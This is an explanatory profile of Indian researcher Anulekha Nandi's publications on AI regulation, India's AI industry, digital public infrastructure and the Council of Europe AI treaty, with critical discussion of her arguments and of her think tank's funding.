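# Anulekha Nandi on AI governance and technology policy in India

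## Who is Anulekha Nandi, and what had India decided about AI when she began writing on it?

Anulekha Nandi is an Indian technology policy researcher who writes about the governance of artificial intelligence. She has published most of that work with the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. Her papers on AI date from spring 2024 onwards and cover how governments should regulate AI, how India can build an AI industry while it depends on foreign chips and models, and the national identity and payment systems India already runs. She wrote many of them with colleagues, and the views in those papers are her co-authors' as well as hers.

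Some terms recur throughout her work. A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and adapts to many uses. The models behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples. Compute means the chips and data centres needed to train and run such models. Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange that government departments and private companies use to build services.

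India's DPI includes Aadhaar, an identity number tied to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between bank accounts instantly. NCAER (2026), an economic research institute in Delhi, groups these with the FASTag system for road tolls and the platform for India's goods and services tax. Much of this rests on India Stack, a set of open programming interfaces that let one organisation's software call on another's. The term DPI is more recent than the systems. Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri (2023) tried to define it in *What is the DPI Approach?*, partly to give diplomats and negotiators words for an idea India was promoting abroad.

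### From digital rights to AI

Nandi came to AI from research on digital rights and technology in development. An earlier biography from the London School of Economics (LSE) lists projects on misinformation, communities' data rights and automated technologies in development work. She was a civil society consultant, representing India, for the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Before that she worked on research projects at LSE, including ones on online child safety and on how digitising public services affects access to social protection. She also researched technology and human rights for Lord Toby Harris in the House of Lords. She has a master's degree in media, communication and development from LSE and a diploma in cyber law from Mumbai.

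Her doctorate, also from LSE, is in management, with a specialism in information systems and innovation. It dealt with managing complex product innovation and algorithmic systems. Her earlier projects mostly concern how technology affects people's rights and access to services. From the doctorate on, her work is more about how states and organisations manage innovation, with rights as one consideration among several.

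In January 2025, Nandi was a Fellow in two ORF centres, one for digital societies and one for security, strategy and technology. A biography from September 2025 mentions only the second. By April 2026, ORF's profile, *Anulekha Nandi*, used the past tense ("was a Fellow"). By mid-2026 she was at the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), an economic policy institute in New Delhi. Her exact title there is unclear, because one version of ICRIER's profile, *Dr. Anulekha Nandi*, lists her as a Visiting Fellow and a second ICRIER profile lists her as a Fellow (Consultant). Neither profile lists any publications, so her known views on AI date from her time at ORF.

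### ORF and its donors

ORF dates from 1990. It started with India's domestic reforms and later moved into international work, according to *Observer Research Foundation*, a grant page from the MacArthur Foundation, one of its American funders. It now has offices in Delhi, Mumbai and Kolkata, and affiliates in North America and the Middle East. It is also close to the Indian government, and runs the Raisina Dialogue, a large annual conference on geopolitics, with the foreign ministry. *Parent Entity*, an investigation in The Caravan magazine, reported that ORF paid for and organised much of the event, while the ministry provided official standing and some money.

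ORF publishes the names of its donors and the amounts they give, quarter by quarter. The latest financial year with figures in both *Domestic contributions received* and *Foreign contributions received* is April 2024 to March 2025, when Nandi was writing much of her work on AI. Donors in India gave about Rs 37 crore that year (a crore is ten million) and foreign donors about Rs 18.5 crore. Reliance Industries, the energy, telecoms and retail conglomerate, gave Rs 22.5 crore, roughly 61% of the domestic total and 41% of all declared donations. The Indian arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco was second with Rs 8.5 crore, and the Gates Foundation was the largest foreign donor with Rs 4.2 crore. Google, Microsoft and Facebook's Indian subsidiary together gave about Rs 1.7 crore, or 3% of all declared donations.

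For a reader of Nandi's work, Reliance is therefore a more important donor to keep in mind than the American technology companies. Around the time India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Reliance announced that it was ready to invest US$110 billion over seven years in AI infrastructure in India, according to ISAS, a South Asia institute in Singapore. A company planning to invest this much gains from policies that favour Indian data centres, and Nandi has recommended that India develop its own AI infrastructure.

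None of this is evidence that Reliance influenced what she wrote. ORF classes the company's money as core funding and general grants, so no particular paper can be traced to it. The recommendation is also common in India. *India's AI Gambit*, from NatStrat, another Indian think tank, calls for the country to at least double its stock of about 38,000 AI chips by 2028. Still, her arguments for domestic compute deserve a closer check because that is where her employer's largest donor had the most at stake.

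### Her main publications

In order of date, her principal works on AI and DPI are these:

- April 2024: a short commentary on AI economies, written alone for Expert Speak, ORF's series of brief opinion articles. ORF published the Hindi version on 26 April.
- May 2024: an ORF occasional paper with Siddharth Yadav. Nandi and Yadav (2024), in *Digital Dreams, Real Challenges*, surveyed the state of India's AI sector, from data and compute to workforce and finance. Their later idea of "collaborative self-reliance" belongs to the same line of work.
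- June 2024: an ORF special report with Samir Saran and Sameer Patil. Saran, Nandi and Patil (2024), in *Moving Horizons*, proposed a framework for regulating AI according to risk. Saran is ORF's president and one of its trustees, which brings this report closer than the others to a statement of the institution's own view.
- January 2025: an edited volume. Nandi, Chandola and Sarma (2025), in *India's AI Imperative*, collected essays by ORF staff and outside contributors on geopolitics, national capacity, sectoral uses and security. Nandi wrote the chapter on compute alone and the one on institutions and governance with Basu Chandola and Debajyoti Chakravarty.
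- July 2025: a chapter with Manisha Rathi on the principles behind India's DPI, in a volume edited by Srinivasan, Sharma and Sarma (2025), *Decoding Digital Public Infrastructure*.
- September 2025: a policy brief on India's approach to AI governance, including its proposed guidelines. Nandi (2025) wrote it alone for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American institute.
- November 2025: an ORF issue brief with Shreya Balasubramani. Nandi and Balasubramani (2025), in *DeepSeek and Global AI Innovation*, examined what the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek meant for competition and for countries that depend on others' technology.
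- November 2025: an Expert Speak article, written alone, on the coming AI Impact Summit. ORF published the Marathi version on 14 November.
- February 2026: "Brave New World", a chapter with four co-authors on technology trends for the year.

The last of these, *Technology: Brave New World*, surveys AI, quantum computing, digital currencies and nanotechnology. ORF credits it to Anirban Sarma "with" Sauradeep Bag, Nandi, Prateek Tripathi and Yadav, without dividing the sections among them, so we cannot attribute the part on AI to Nandi alone, although it is the closest to her usual subjects. In that part, Sarma and colleagues expected attention in 2026 to shift from AI safety and regulation towards the uses and effects of AI, with the United States and China still dominant. They also expected governance to fragment, and contrasted American deregulation with the European Union's strict AI Act,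 which some observers think will hold back innovation. They hoped that countries of the Global South would gain a stronger voice between these approaches, and pointed to India's AI governance guidelines and a 2025 statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies.

The AI section's predictions are cautious, and it contains little argument for them. It also gets the European timetable slightly wrong, since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, with August 2026 as one of the later dates. The section is useful here mainly because it indicates where the five authors placed India, somewhere between the American and European models.

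### Indian AI policy up to spring 2024

India had no law specifically on AI when Nandi began writing about it. It had a strategy, a set of voluntary principles and a general law on personal data that was not yet in operation. It had also just tried asking companies to seek permission, but the experiment was brief and confused.

In June 2018 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence under the slogan "AI for All". It presented AI chiefly as a tool for development and picked out five fields where the public benefit might be large: health, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. When Nandi and her co-editors planned *India's AI Imperative* more than six years later, they still built its section on sectors around four of the five.

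The strategy raised questions of privacy, bias and accountability but left most of them for later. NITI Aayog returned to them in 2021 with a two-part document on responsible AI. The first part set out seven principles, which it grounded in the Indian constitution:

- safety and reliability
- equality
- inclusivity and non-discrimination
- privacy and security
- transparency
- accountability
- the protection and reinforcement of positive human values

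The second part discussed how government, companies and researchers might put the principles into practice. All of this was advice, so a company that ignored it broke no rule, and a person harmed by an AI system gained no new way to complain. Nandi later treated the 2021 document as an expansion of India's existing approach, which the country then reaffirmed in international forums such as the G20. Her reading of the principles is fair, though it makes India's policy look more consistent than it was in the spring of 2024.

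Binding law came with the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of August 2023. The Act covers personal data in digital form, whether or not AI is involved. An organisation needs a person's consent to process such data, unless the purpose is on a list of "legitimate uses". A new Data Protection Board can impose penalties of up to Rs 250 crore. The Act does not apply to personal data that people have themselves made public. This exemption matters a great deal to developers of foundation models, who train them largely on text and images from the open web, because it puts some of their training data outside the Act. How much is hard to determine, since a developer who copies a web page rarely knows whether the person described on it put the information there.

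The Act also affects DPI. An extract from *Decoding Digital Public Infrastructure*, published in The Sunday Guardian as *Decoding digital public infrastructure for India's future*, gives two examples. India's digital health records will need careful handling of explicit consent because the data are so sensitive. FASTag will face privacy and data localisation requirements, which will grow as drivers start to use the tags to pay for parking and fuel. In spring 2024, however, these duties were not yet in force, because the government did not issue the rules needed to bring the Act into operation until November 2025.

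In April 2023 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy, told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. Less than a year later it appeared to change its position. In February 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that angered ministers, and on 1 March MeitY sent an advisory to online platforms. It told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to users in India, and to label the output of such models as possibly wrong.

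The advisory contained no test of when a model was reliable enough to need no permission. Since every generative model sometimes produces false answers, a literal reading would have covered all of them. The advisory's legal force was also unclear. MeitY based it on the duties of online intermediaries under existing information technology law, which set up no licensing system for AI models. Startup founders and investors objected, and within days the responsible minister said the requirement was aimed at large platforms, not startups.

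On 7 March the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme to spend public money on compute, datasets and models. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with one that dropped the need for permission. Platforms could now offer an under-tested model if they labelled its output as possibly unreliable. The new advisory also asked them to mark synthetic content that could be used as misinformation or a deepfake, so that its origin could be identified. The government had still not settled which risks would justify intervening before a model's release, or which body should decide. Saran and colleagues published their own answer to these questions in June.

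## How does she think AI should be regulated, within countries and between them?

Nandi sets out her views on AI regulation most fully in *Moving Horizons*, her June 2024 report with Samir Saran and Sameer Patil. The report recommends regulation that varies with how much harm a system could do, starts with cooperation, and becomes stricter when a company does not cooperate.

*Moving Horizons* is based on a keynote Saran gave at Stanford University in April 2024, according to a footnote, so its ideas did not all begin with Nandi. Her contribution is easiest to see in the passages on liability and international law. ORF's listing of her articles shows that she wrote alone about AI personhood and liability in March, and the report cites her May commentary on the first AI treaty.

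### Why weighing innovation against risk is not enough

Governments often treat AI regulation as a trade-off between encouraging innovation and preventing harm. Saran and colleagues think this is too simple, partly because AI systems can change after a regulator has assessed them. Their example is Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users and was posting racist and antisemitic messages within a day. Tay is an extreme case, since most chatbots in 2024 changed only when their developers updated them, but an update can also make an earlier assessment out of date.

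The paper adds that harms have become harder to see since Tay. Many models share the same flawed datasets, and companies build those models into other products. It is difficult to trace which dataset, model or company caused a harm, and the law does not settle who is liable.

They illustrate the legal confusion with two cases about creative work. Starting in 2018, the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler asked patent offices around the world to recognise his AI system, DABUS, as an inventor. Offices in Australia, Britain, the United States, New Zealand and Europe refused, because only a person can legally be an inventor. South Africa accepted in July 2021, although its patent office does not examine the merits of applications. In the Indian case, the Copyright Office rejected one application in 2020 on behalf of an AI system called RAGHAV, then accepted another that listed the system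 as co-author with its human creator. The office later issued a withdrawal notice and asked the human author to explain the tool's legal status.

These cases are about who can own a work, not who pays for damage. A court could hold a bank responsible for a faulty lending tool without deciding whether software can be an inventor. The authors' discussion of liability is more useful. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for defects, but it is hard to define a defect in software whose behaviour its maker could not foresee. If the law treated an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it, the deployer would be liable, and the authors expect few deployers to accept that. Making the system a legal person would raise the question of whether it could own property or sign contracts. The authors do not choose between these options.

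### The two theories behind the framework

Responsive regulation comes largely from the Australian scholar John Braithwaite. *Moving Horizons* cites a 2006 article of his, and he set out an earlier version of the argument in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* (2005). He pictures enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator normally starts at the base by talking to the firm, however serious the offence. If talking fails, the regulator imposes gradually increasing penalties, and if those fail, it takes away the firm's licence. When the firm reforms, the regulator moves back down the pyramid.

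Each level suits a different kind of firm. Persuasion works on managers who want to comply, and penalties work on those who have calculated that breaking the law is profitable. Some managers are not competent to comply, and the regulator has to remove them. Braithwaite supports starting with persuasion by citing a study of MBA students in which personal moral codes predicted compliance better than fear of sanctions. But the study measured what students said they would do, which is weak evidence about companies.

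The approach costs little if firms believe the regulator will go to the top of the pyramid, because most will then settle near the base. But it needs what Braithwaite calls a "big stick", and many developing countries lack the money and trained staff for one. He proposed networked escalation for these countries. The state first relies on firms to regulate themselves. If that fails, it enlists two outside partners, such as a non-governmental organisation (NGO) and a professional body, and then two more. In *Responsive Regulation*, a short account on his website, he also describes a pyramid of supports, in which the best companies raise standards and help the others improve. Saran and colleagues adopt both pyramids.

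Risk-based regulation helps a regulator decide where to direct its limited resources. In *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (2010), Black and Baldwin describe how the regulator starts from the risks it wants to manage rather than the rules it has to enforce. It decides how much risk it will tolerate, estimates how severe and likely each harm is, scores firms or activities on that basis, and sends its inspectors where the scores are highest. The scores can look more exact than they are, since rare events leave too little data for reliable probabilities. Black and Baldwin also note a widespread perception that risk-based regulation failed to protect the British public in the banking crisis of 2007–9.

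The two theories can conflict because a risk score sorts cases in advance, while Braithwaite would start with dialogue even at an unsafe nuclear plant, unless there was a compelling reason not to. Saran and colleagues let the response depend on "risk classification and severity", but they do not say which systems are dangerous enough for regulators to skip the cooperative steps.

### The four components, with an example

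*Moving Horizons* has four components but no worked example, so the following one is hypothetical. An Indian lender builds a credit-scoring tool on a foundation model from an American developer. A consumer group then finds that, among applicants with the same incomes and repayment records, the lender approves 60% of the men and 45% of the women.

The framework begins with regulators' ability to notice new problems and reorganise to deal with them. In this case they have to decide which of them is responsible. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, supervises lenders, while MeitY leads on AI. An RBI inspector who understands lending may not know how to test a language model, so the RBI would have to hire or borrow someone who does.

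The regulators then map the risk, its causes and who is responsible. The foundation model may have learned associations between gender and money from its training text, in which case the American developer bears some responsibility. Or the lender may be responsible because it trained the tool on its own past decisions, which favoured men, or set a cut-off score that excludes more women. To tell these causes apart, the lender could change only the sex on an application and compare the scores, then repeat the test on the foundation model without the lender's data. It might still need the developer's help to explain the result.

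The third component is compliance and support. Governments, businesses, users and academics agree on standards and revise them as the technology changes. For this tool, a standard might require the lender to report approval and default rates for men and women before launch and every three months after that. Support might mean a shared set of test loan applications, which small lenders could not afford to develop themselves.

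The last component is networked escalation, which could go as follows:

1. **Self-regulation:** The lender investigates, publishes the gap and promises to close it within three months.
2. **Industry and professional bodies:** The gap remains, so an association of financial technology companies reviews the tool and threatens to expel the lender.
3. **State regulators:** The lender still does not fix the tool, so the RBI inspects it, orders changes and imposes a fine.
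4. **Shutdown:** The RBI orders the lender to stop using the tool.

Braithwaite meant his network to spare a weak state from having to intervene more and more forcefully. *Moving Horizons* brings the state back for the last two steps, so its version still depends on a capable regulator. India has one in banking, but no equivalent for, say, the software companies use to screen job applicants.

### Who decides to escalate, and against whom?

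Saran and colleagues do not say who decides that self-regulation has failed, or what counts as failure. In the example, the lender could argue that the remaining gap reflects real differences in default rates, and an association that depends on lenders for its income might agree. The RBI could prevent much of this dispute by setting the measure, the acceptable gap and the deadline at the start. Those choices would be partly political. Black and Baldwin point out that, in practice, politics often determines how much risk a regulator tolerates.

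Regulators also risk growing too close to the companies they supervise. Braithwaite would guard against this by involving NGOs directly in overseeing enforcement. Saran and colleagues want users to help write the standards, but give neither users nor NGOs a role in deciding when to escalate.

The American developer is harder to regulate than the lender, and none of the four steps applies to it directly. India could forbid Indian companies to use the model, make public contracts conditional on testing, or bargain with access to its large market. But the developer would know that a ban would also hurt the Indian companies that rely on the model. MeitY's quick retreat from its permission rule probably made such threats less convincing.

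Braithwaite also thinks multinationals are much harder for developing countries to regulate than domestic firms. He suggests enlisting others who have power over them, including foreign governments and auditors from their headquarters. For example, an NGO can use the European Union's influence against an American company. Saran and colleagues mostly treat European rules as limiting developing countries' ability to compete. But if those rules made a developer test and document its model, an Indian regulator could use the results. The framework would be stronger if it included foreign regulators among the partners India can call on.

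### Indian doubts about self-regulation

Many Indian civil society groups consider self-regulation self-serving and unlikely to change harmful behaviour, according to Amlan Mohanty, who interviewed more than a dozen experts for a paper on AI self-regulation in India. The groups point to how companies already handle personal data and bias against marginalised groups, and to how little companies disclose about the risks in each country. Many of the civil society experts see some use for voluntary measures but want binding rules alongside them.

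*Moving Horizons* argues that companies will cooperate if they can see that the government is able to escalate. Mohanty describes a similar understanding in India, where the government is expected to introduce binding rules if voluntary efforts fail. However, he defines self-regulation as free from the threat of legal enforcement, and some executives told him they would take part only on that condition. By his definition, the first step in *Moving Horizons* is not pure self-regulation, because the government could escalate to a shutdown.

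The threat partly answers the objection because it gives a company a reason to behave, at least where a body like the RBI can carry it out. But it doesn't help the women who are refused loans during the first two steps, while the lender and its association are still looking into the tool. Binding rules from the start would give these women immediate grounds for complaint, and such rules seem to me better for decisions about credit, jobs or medical care. Voluntary measures make more sense where mistakes are minor and easy to reverse.

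### The comparison with vaccines

Saran and colleagues also propose testing AI in stages, as COVID-19 vaccines were. In their account, developers tested vaccines in a controlled setting, then on a large population, and only then sold them. Governments did not skip the tests even in an emergency. They suggest that the same sequence could show how an imported foundation model affects local people once Indian companies have built their own software on top of it.

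The comparison is a good argument for testing before release, which would benefit the lending tool. A trial on past applications, followed by one on a limited number of new applicants, could reveal the gap before the tool affected everyone. But an approved vaccine keeps the same formula, and its maker needs the regulator's agreement to change it significantly. The American developer could update its model overnight, and the lender's test results would then apply only to the old version. People can also use a foundation model for thousands of purposes that nobody has tested, whereas a vaccine has only one.

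Medical regulators address some of this by monitoring vaccines after approval. A closer equivalent for AI would require new tests after each major update and continuous reporting of harm. The report also calls for periodic evaluations, similar to financial audits, which would partly meet these requirements.

A bigger difficulty is that vaccine makers cannot sell a vaccine until a regulator approves it, whereas networked escalation can begin with companies regulating themselves. The paper does not specify which approach should apply to which AI systems. If it means compulsory approval for many systems, the proposal is close to the permission requirement that MeitY had just abandoned.

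### Which harms does the framework cover?

In 2024, AI was already causing most of the harms described in the report. They include biased facial recognition, hiring and credit decisions, false or toxic output, the use of personal data without reward, and the concentration of data and compute in a few large American companies. The authors also discuss military AI, and they give a section to voice assistants and sex robots, which they think reinforce the objectification of women.

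They describe AI as increasingly autonomous, but their concern is who owns its output and who is liable for it. They do not discuss the loss of human control over advanced AI systems. Their final step, shutdown, assumes that a regulator can still switch the system off. Escalation also means waiting for a milder response to fail, which is a poor way to handle irreversible harm.

This omission is not unusual in Indian policy writing, but it is not universal. Mohanty lists loss of control among the risks that India should use to classify AI systems, but he thought superintelligence might need no regulation at that stage, because the risks were unclear and there was no tangible evidence of harm. International discussion has also moved away from the subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces how the focus of the global AI summits shifted from existential risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 to AI's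 practical effects in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of these summits held in the Global South.

### Global rules and the first AI treaty

Saran and colleagues think international AI governance relies too much on ethics and too little on law. Governments and companies have agreed on many principles for AI, but nobody can enforce them. Some principles also conflict in practice, as when protecting privacy makes it harder to collect data that represent everyone. Saran and colleagues complain that when the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in March 2024, it did not propose any discussion of changes to international law.

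They argue that developing countries lose most from this. People there supply data, while the profits go mainly to companies in the United States and China. The European Union writes rules that apply beyond its borders, and technology companies negotiate with it but ignore most other governments. The authors want common international standards that leave countries room to build their own AI industries.

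The report shows that the principles are weak, but not that they have displaced binding law. Without them, governments might have agreed on nothing. India preferred voluntary principles at home, and *Moving Horizons* would let many companies start with self-regulation.

The Council of Europe did adopt a binding AI treaty while the paper was being written. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* dates the adoption to 17 May 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention commits governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Nandi responded on 22 May in an ORF commentary, "The first international AI treaty: Progress with caveats".

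*Moving Horizons* repeats her two main objections, citing the commentary for both: the treaty sets few clear obligations beyond general principles, and it does not settle who is liable when AI causes harm. Dhyeya IAS's *The First International AI Treaty* (2024), a summary for civil service candidates, credits ORF without naming Nandi but evidently follows her article. It adds that countries with different tolerance for risk may interpret the principles differently. A European expert group had recommended in 2019 that victims should have a single party to sue, whoever can best manage the risk, but the treaty leaves such choices to each country.

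The summary also rightly criticises how few outside countries took part. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* lists 11 non-member states in the negotiations, none of them in Africa or South Asia. The problem goes beyond this treaty, since the Kubernein Initiative (2025) counts 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that belong to none of the prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. India is better placed than most of them because it belongs to the G20 and signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

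Another complaint in the summary, that countries had only until 5 September 2024 to declare their compliance, is mistaken. According to SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention*, that was the date of the first signatures, not a deadline for national laws. The error may be the summary's rather than Nandi's.

Her point about liability is fair, but framework treaties often leave such details to national law, and this one does require countries to provide remedies. Later critics have focused on its exemptions. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the treaty to have limited effect because it exempts national security and most private-sector activity. The private-sector exemption matters most for Nandi's concerns, since governments can choose "other measures" for companies instead of applying the treaty's provisions to them directly. Stoyanova (2025) found from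 the negotiating documents that the drafters had lowered the level of protection. Enforcement is also weak. Lawyers quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* describe a vague duty to report on activities, with no strict criteria for enforcement. All this supports Nandi's broader view that the treaty was progress but its principles needed firmer obligations.

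The treaty's first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union, according to NYU JIPEL's *The World's First Ever International AI Treaty*. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. In autumn 2026 the Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* still presented it as the first internationally binding legal text on AI, but it is unclear whether it had enough ratifications by then. India took no part in the negotiations and was not among the first signatories. It could still join, because the Council's conventions are open to non-members, as the Global Public Policy Institute's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) notes. But it would then be accepting rules that other countries had written, which Saran and colleagues want developing countries to avoid.

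## How does she think India can build its own AI while relying on foreign technology?

India relies on other countries for the chips, cloud services and foundation models behind much of its AI. In *Digital Dreams, Real Challenges* (May 2024), Nandi and Yadav recommend that India keep using this technology while it builds its own, an approach they call collaborative self-reliance.

### India's strengths and shortages

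Nandi and Yadav see skilled people as India's main advantage. Developers in India contributed 24% of the AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2022, compared with 14% for US developers. But Indian projects received the fewest stars, GitHub's version of likes, of any country in the comparison. India was also short of about 213,000 AI professionals, and its engineering students tended to go abroad for doctorates.

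India has plenty of data, but different government bodies hold it in different formats, and developers have to clean and label it before using it. Text in Indian languages is harder to find. None of these languages was among the ten most common on the internet, so commercial developers had little reason to put them ahead of English.

For computing power, the paper cites AIRAWAT, a government AI supercomputer with a peak speed of about 13 petaFLOPS, or 13 quadrillion calculations a second. Nandi and Yadav compare it with an American machine that reaches 23.5 petaFLOPS and a Chinese one that reaches 61.4. Those two were no longer among the very fastest. Frontier, another American supercomputer, had passed 1,000 petaFLOPS in 2022, so India was much further behind than the comparison suggests.

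Indian AI companies raised $3.24 billion from private investors in 2022, compared with $13.4 billion in China and $47.4 billion in the United States. Indian startups also lacked patient capital, because venture capital firms rarely support a company through a long period of collecting data.

These shortages make one another worse. For example, a startup building an assistant for Marathi-speaking farmers might have investors who want revenue now, so it can't spend years without income gathering Marathi text to train its own model. Instead, it pays an American developer for a model that is weaker in Marathi than in English, and rents servers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Its payments help those companies improve their products, but no one has built the Marathi dataset, so the next startup faces the same choice.

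Public money could break this cycle, but India had less to spend than the United States. The government had approved about INR 100 billion ($1.2 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. Nandi and Yadav compare this with the $1.7 billion that American government departments allocated to non-defence AI research in a single year. The American allocation was about seven times larger per year.

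Most of the paper's economic forecasts come from consultancies, which sell advice on adopting AI. PwC estimates that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and McKinsey expects $2.4–4.4 trillion from generative AI. EY estimates that generative AI could add a cumulative $1.2–1.5 trillion to India's GDP over seven years. Inc42, an Indian startup news site, forecasts that AI could add $1 trillion to India's economy by 2035. Nandi and Yadav do not examine the assumptions behind these numbers, but their argument doesn't depend on them because the shortages would matter even if the gains were much smaller.

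### What collaborative self-reliance means

Nandi and Yadav contrast their approach with those of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. In their account, large technology companies and venture capital drove AI in the United States. The Chinese government chose established companies such as Alibaba and Tencent to lead in particular fields. It also formed a task force of 15 companies, which shared data, algorithms and models with smaller firms. Nandi and Yadav say both countries made large economic gains, but they associate the American model with overvalued companies and layoffs, and think that state direction can limit what innovators try.

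Under collaborative self-reliance, India would make better use of the skills it already has, work with partners on what it lacks, and develop its own infrastructure and platforms. The state would do more than in the paper's American model and give companies fewer orders than in its Chinese one. The contrast with America is a little too simple, since the paper also reports that the American government spent $3.3 billion on AI contracts in 2022.

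The definition also leaves out which technologies India must eventually own and which it can safely keep buying. A country might decide, for example, that it needs its own language datasets and data centres but can import chips. Without such a choice, almost any deal with a foreign company could count as a step towards self-reliance.

### Bhashini as an example

Bhashini, MeitY's translation platform for Indian languages, illustrates the method. The EkStep Foundation, an Indian philanthropy, provided initial funding. AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, worked on the code with two companies, Tarento and Thoughtworks. AI4Bharat, three IITs and C-DAC, the government's computing centre, contributed datasets and models. The finished service ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

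This division of work made sense in 2024. Microsoft had little commercial reason to collect speech and text in India's smaller languages, but it already had data centres. Indian researchers could focus on the part that nobody else would do well, and the public got a service sooner than if MeitY had waited for a domestic cloud.

Nandi and Yadav write that Bhashini showed an intent to move to Indian technology. Their description supports this for the data and models but not for the cloud, and they give no date for leaving Azure. Moving can get harder each year as engineers adapt their software to a cloud provider's tools. But the datasets and models came largely from Indian institutions, so MeitY could move the service to an Indian data centre if it was willing to pay for the work, though the chips there would probably still be American designs.

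### The six recommendations

Nandi and Yadav end with six proposals:

- Set common standards for all government data, so that startups can combine datasets from different departments.
- Draw up a roadmap for moving to Indian technology, with timelines and milestones.
- Spend public money on foundation models, hardware and development tools that venture capital will not fund.
- Support open-source developers, whose code anyone can use and modify, to reduce dependence on large technology companies.
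- Improve research funding and facilities so that talented people stay, and simplify the patent process.
- Set standards for trust, risk and security management (TRiSM), which covers such things as explaining a model's output, monitoring it after release and protecting it from attack.

The roadmap is the most important of these, because it would stop a temporary partnership from becoming permanent. It is also the part of the paper that most needs detail, but Nandi and Yadav leave all the milestones to the government. A milestone might require Bhashini to run on an Indian-owned cloud by a certain year, or public bodies to show that they could switch to another model within a month.

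### What India had done by late 2026

Progress has been clearest on compute. The IndiaAI Mission originally aimed to provide 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used for AI. NatStrat wants to double the stock of about 38,000 AI chips, which is already nearly four times that target. The mission's exact budget was Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years, according to the Carnegie Endowment, slightly more than the rounded figure in *Digital Dreams, Real Challenges*. This is the planned total and doesn't show how much the mission has spent.

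India also has domestic models that it lacked in 2024. Ahead of the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the Nagaland Post reported that subsidised compute was helping three startups, Sarvam AI, Soket AI and Gnani AI, build language models without the capital that large technology companies have. Sarvam presented two models at the summit, the larger with 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Nandi and Yadav had thought private investors would not fund this kind of work. In March 2025, the government also opened AIKosh, a platform where developers can find datasets and models. Putting datasets in one place is useful, but it does not make departments record their data in the same way.

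Foreign companies still supply most of the technology underlying India's AI. A 2025 Business Standard editorial, *Safeguarding Competition in India's AI Market*, named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as dominant in India's cloud market, and Nvidia, Intel and AMD as the leaders in AI chips. Sen (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and India's Industrial Strategy* that foreign firms also dominate the country's data layer, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia have made deals with Indian IT companies. So although India has far more compute than in 2024, it still depends almost as much on the companies that make it.

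Chips and models may be the wrong things to count. Vipra (2024), in *What Would a People-centred AI Policy for India Look Like?*, argues that technological sovereignty should mean developing suitable solutions to real problems, and that the number of startups or the funds they raise is a poor measure of leadership. Sam Pitroda, a senior figure in the opposition Congress party, takes a similar view. He told Jha (2026), in *'India in bad position on AI'*, that India had made very little progress as a nation, and asked whether AI could help clear its backlog of court cases. Whether AI helps with such problems is a fair test, though Pitroda exaggerates when he adds that the country has no AI policy. By that test, a translation service that people use is better evidence of success than a stock of GPUs. *Digital Dreams, Real Challenges* relies heavily on funding totals and rankings, and has much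 less on whether AI had improved any public service.

### Her case for public compute

Nandi returned to the subject in January 2025 in *India's AI Imperative*, a volume she edited with colleagues. The editors argue in their joint introduction that India's capabilities depend on geopolitics as much as on its own institutions. American and Chinese companies control key resources, European law applies beyond Europe, and India has to plan around both. They also note that international rankings of India differ widely. The International Monetary Fund placed it 72nd of 174 countries for AI readiness, while Boston Consulting Group put it in the top ten of 73. The introduction mistakenly describes AI as helping India become a $26 trillion economy by 2027. The article it cites gives that figure for 2047, the centenary of independence.

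In her own chapter, Nandi asks whether the government should build computing capacity or buy it from large cloud companies and distribute it. The question mattered because nearly 45% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget was for compute. Some experts had warned against spending public money on hardware that would soon be out of date, and thought private companies were better placed to manage the risks. Nandi adds two facts that support their view: Meta alone planned to have the equivalent of 600,000 GPUs, 60 times India's target, and AIRAWAT had recently suffered a maintenance failure and lost data.

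She nevertheless supports public investment because it gives universities access to machines they could not otherwise afford and teaches public institutions how to run them. Her example is AI4Bharat, which trained language models with Sarvam on C-DAC's supercomputers. This is good evidence that researchers need cheap access, but they could also get it through vouchers for private data centres. The argument about learning is a better reason for public ownership. To support it, she would have to show that C-DAC now runs its machines more reliably, and the AIRAWAT failure is evidence against this.

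She would combine public computing infrastructure with a marketplace in which private data centres bid to offer computing power at the lowest rates. She would also support Indian hardware. One project she describes would link 10,000 small data centres across the country, though it was still a proof of concept and would need better electricity and internet connections outside the biggest cities. Another possibility is RISC-V, an open standard that lets engineers design processors without paying for a licence. She admits it is uncertain whether such chips could handle advanced AI.

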